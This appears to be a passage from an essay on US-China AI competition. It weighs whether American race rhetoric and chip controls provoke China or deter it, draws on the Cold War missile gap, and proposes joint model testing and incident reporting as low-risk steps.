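Others think China's pursuit of AI has little to do with what Americans say. In 2017, five years before the first American controls on advanced chips, the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. If China would pursue AI just as hard regardless, changing the American tone would achieve nothing, and a pause would give China time to catch up. Anthropic relies partly on the deterrence model in its case for chip controls, because it assumes the Chinese government would exploit a lead.

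The 2017 plan is good evidence that Chinese ambition came before the chip controls, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The plan's goal was to lead an industry by 2030, which is different from rushing to build superintelligence. Some Americans, including Ted Cruz, were also talking about a race by 2016. Even if China decided on its own to become strong in AI, it could still respond to American pressure by moving faster, sharing less or skipping precautions.

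American actions probably affect Beijing more than American rhetoric does. Chip controls cost Chinese companies money and slow them down, whatever anyone calls the controls. If Washington dropped the word "race" but kept the controls, Chinese officials would have little reason to feel safer. Critics of race rhetoric therefore have to say what they would do about the controls, which some of them may want to keep for safety reasons.

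Both sides can draw on the history of the missile gap. American planners reacted to Soviet boasts with a build-up that the real Soviet force did not justify, which is how a spiral begins. But much of the early Soviet build-up was not a reply to Kennedy's. In an estimate published by the Office of the Historian, American agencies counted 105 to 120 working Soviet launchers in October 1963, all at complexes started before December 1961. The agencies also believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

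Khrushchev's behaviour also fits the deterrence model. He tried to win concessions by claiming an advantage he didn't have, and the September 1961 estimate exposed the bluff as the Berlin crisis neared its peak. A more relaxed American policy might have encouraged him. An accurate count let Washington resist his demands without believing it was losing, which neither the alarming forecasts nor a policy of reassurance alone could have done.

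For AI, the two models support trying steps that would do the United States little harm if China took advantage of them. The two governments could test a few frontier AI models together, as scholars at Fudan University have suggested, or use the planned hotline to report serious incidents. If China reported its own incidents and let outsiders check a model before release, broader mutual restraint would become more plausible. If it only collected information about American models, the United States would have lost little. A refusal would be hard to interpret while the chip controls remain in place, since a frightened government and an ambitious one could both refuse.
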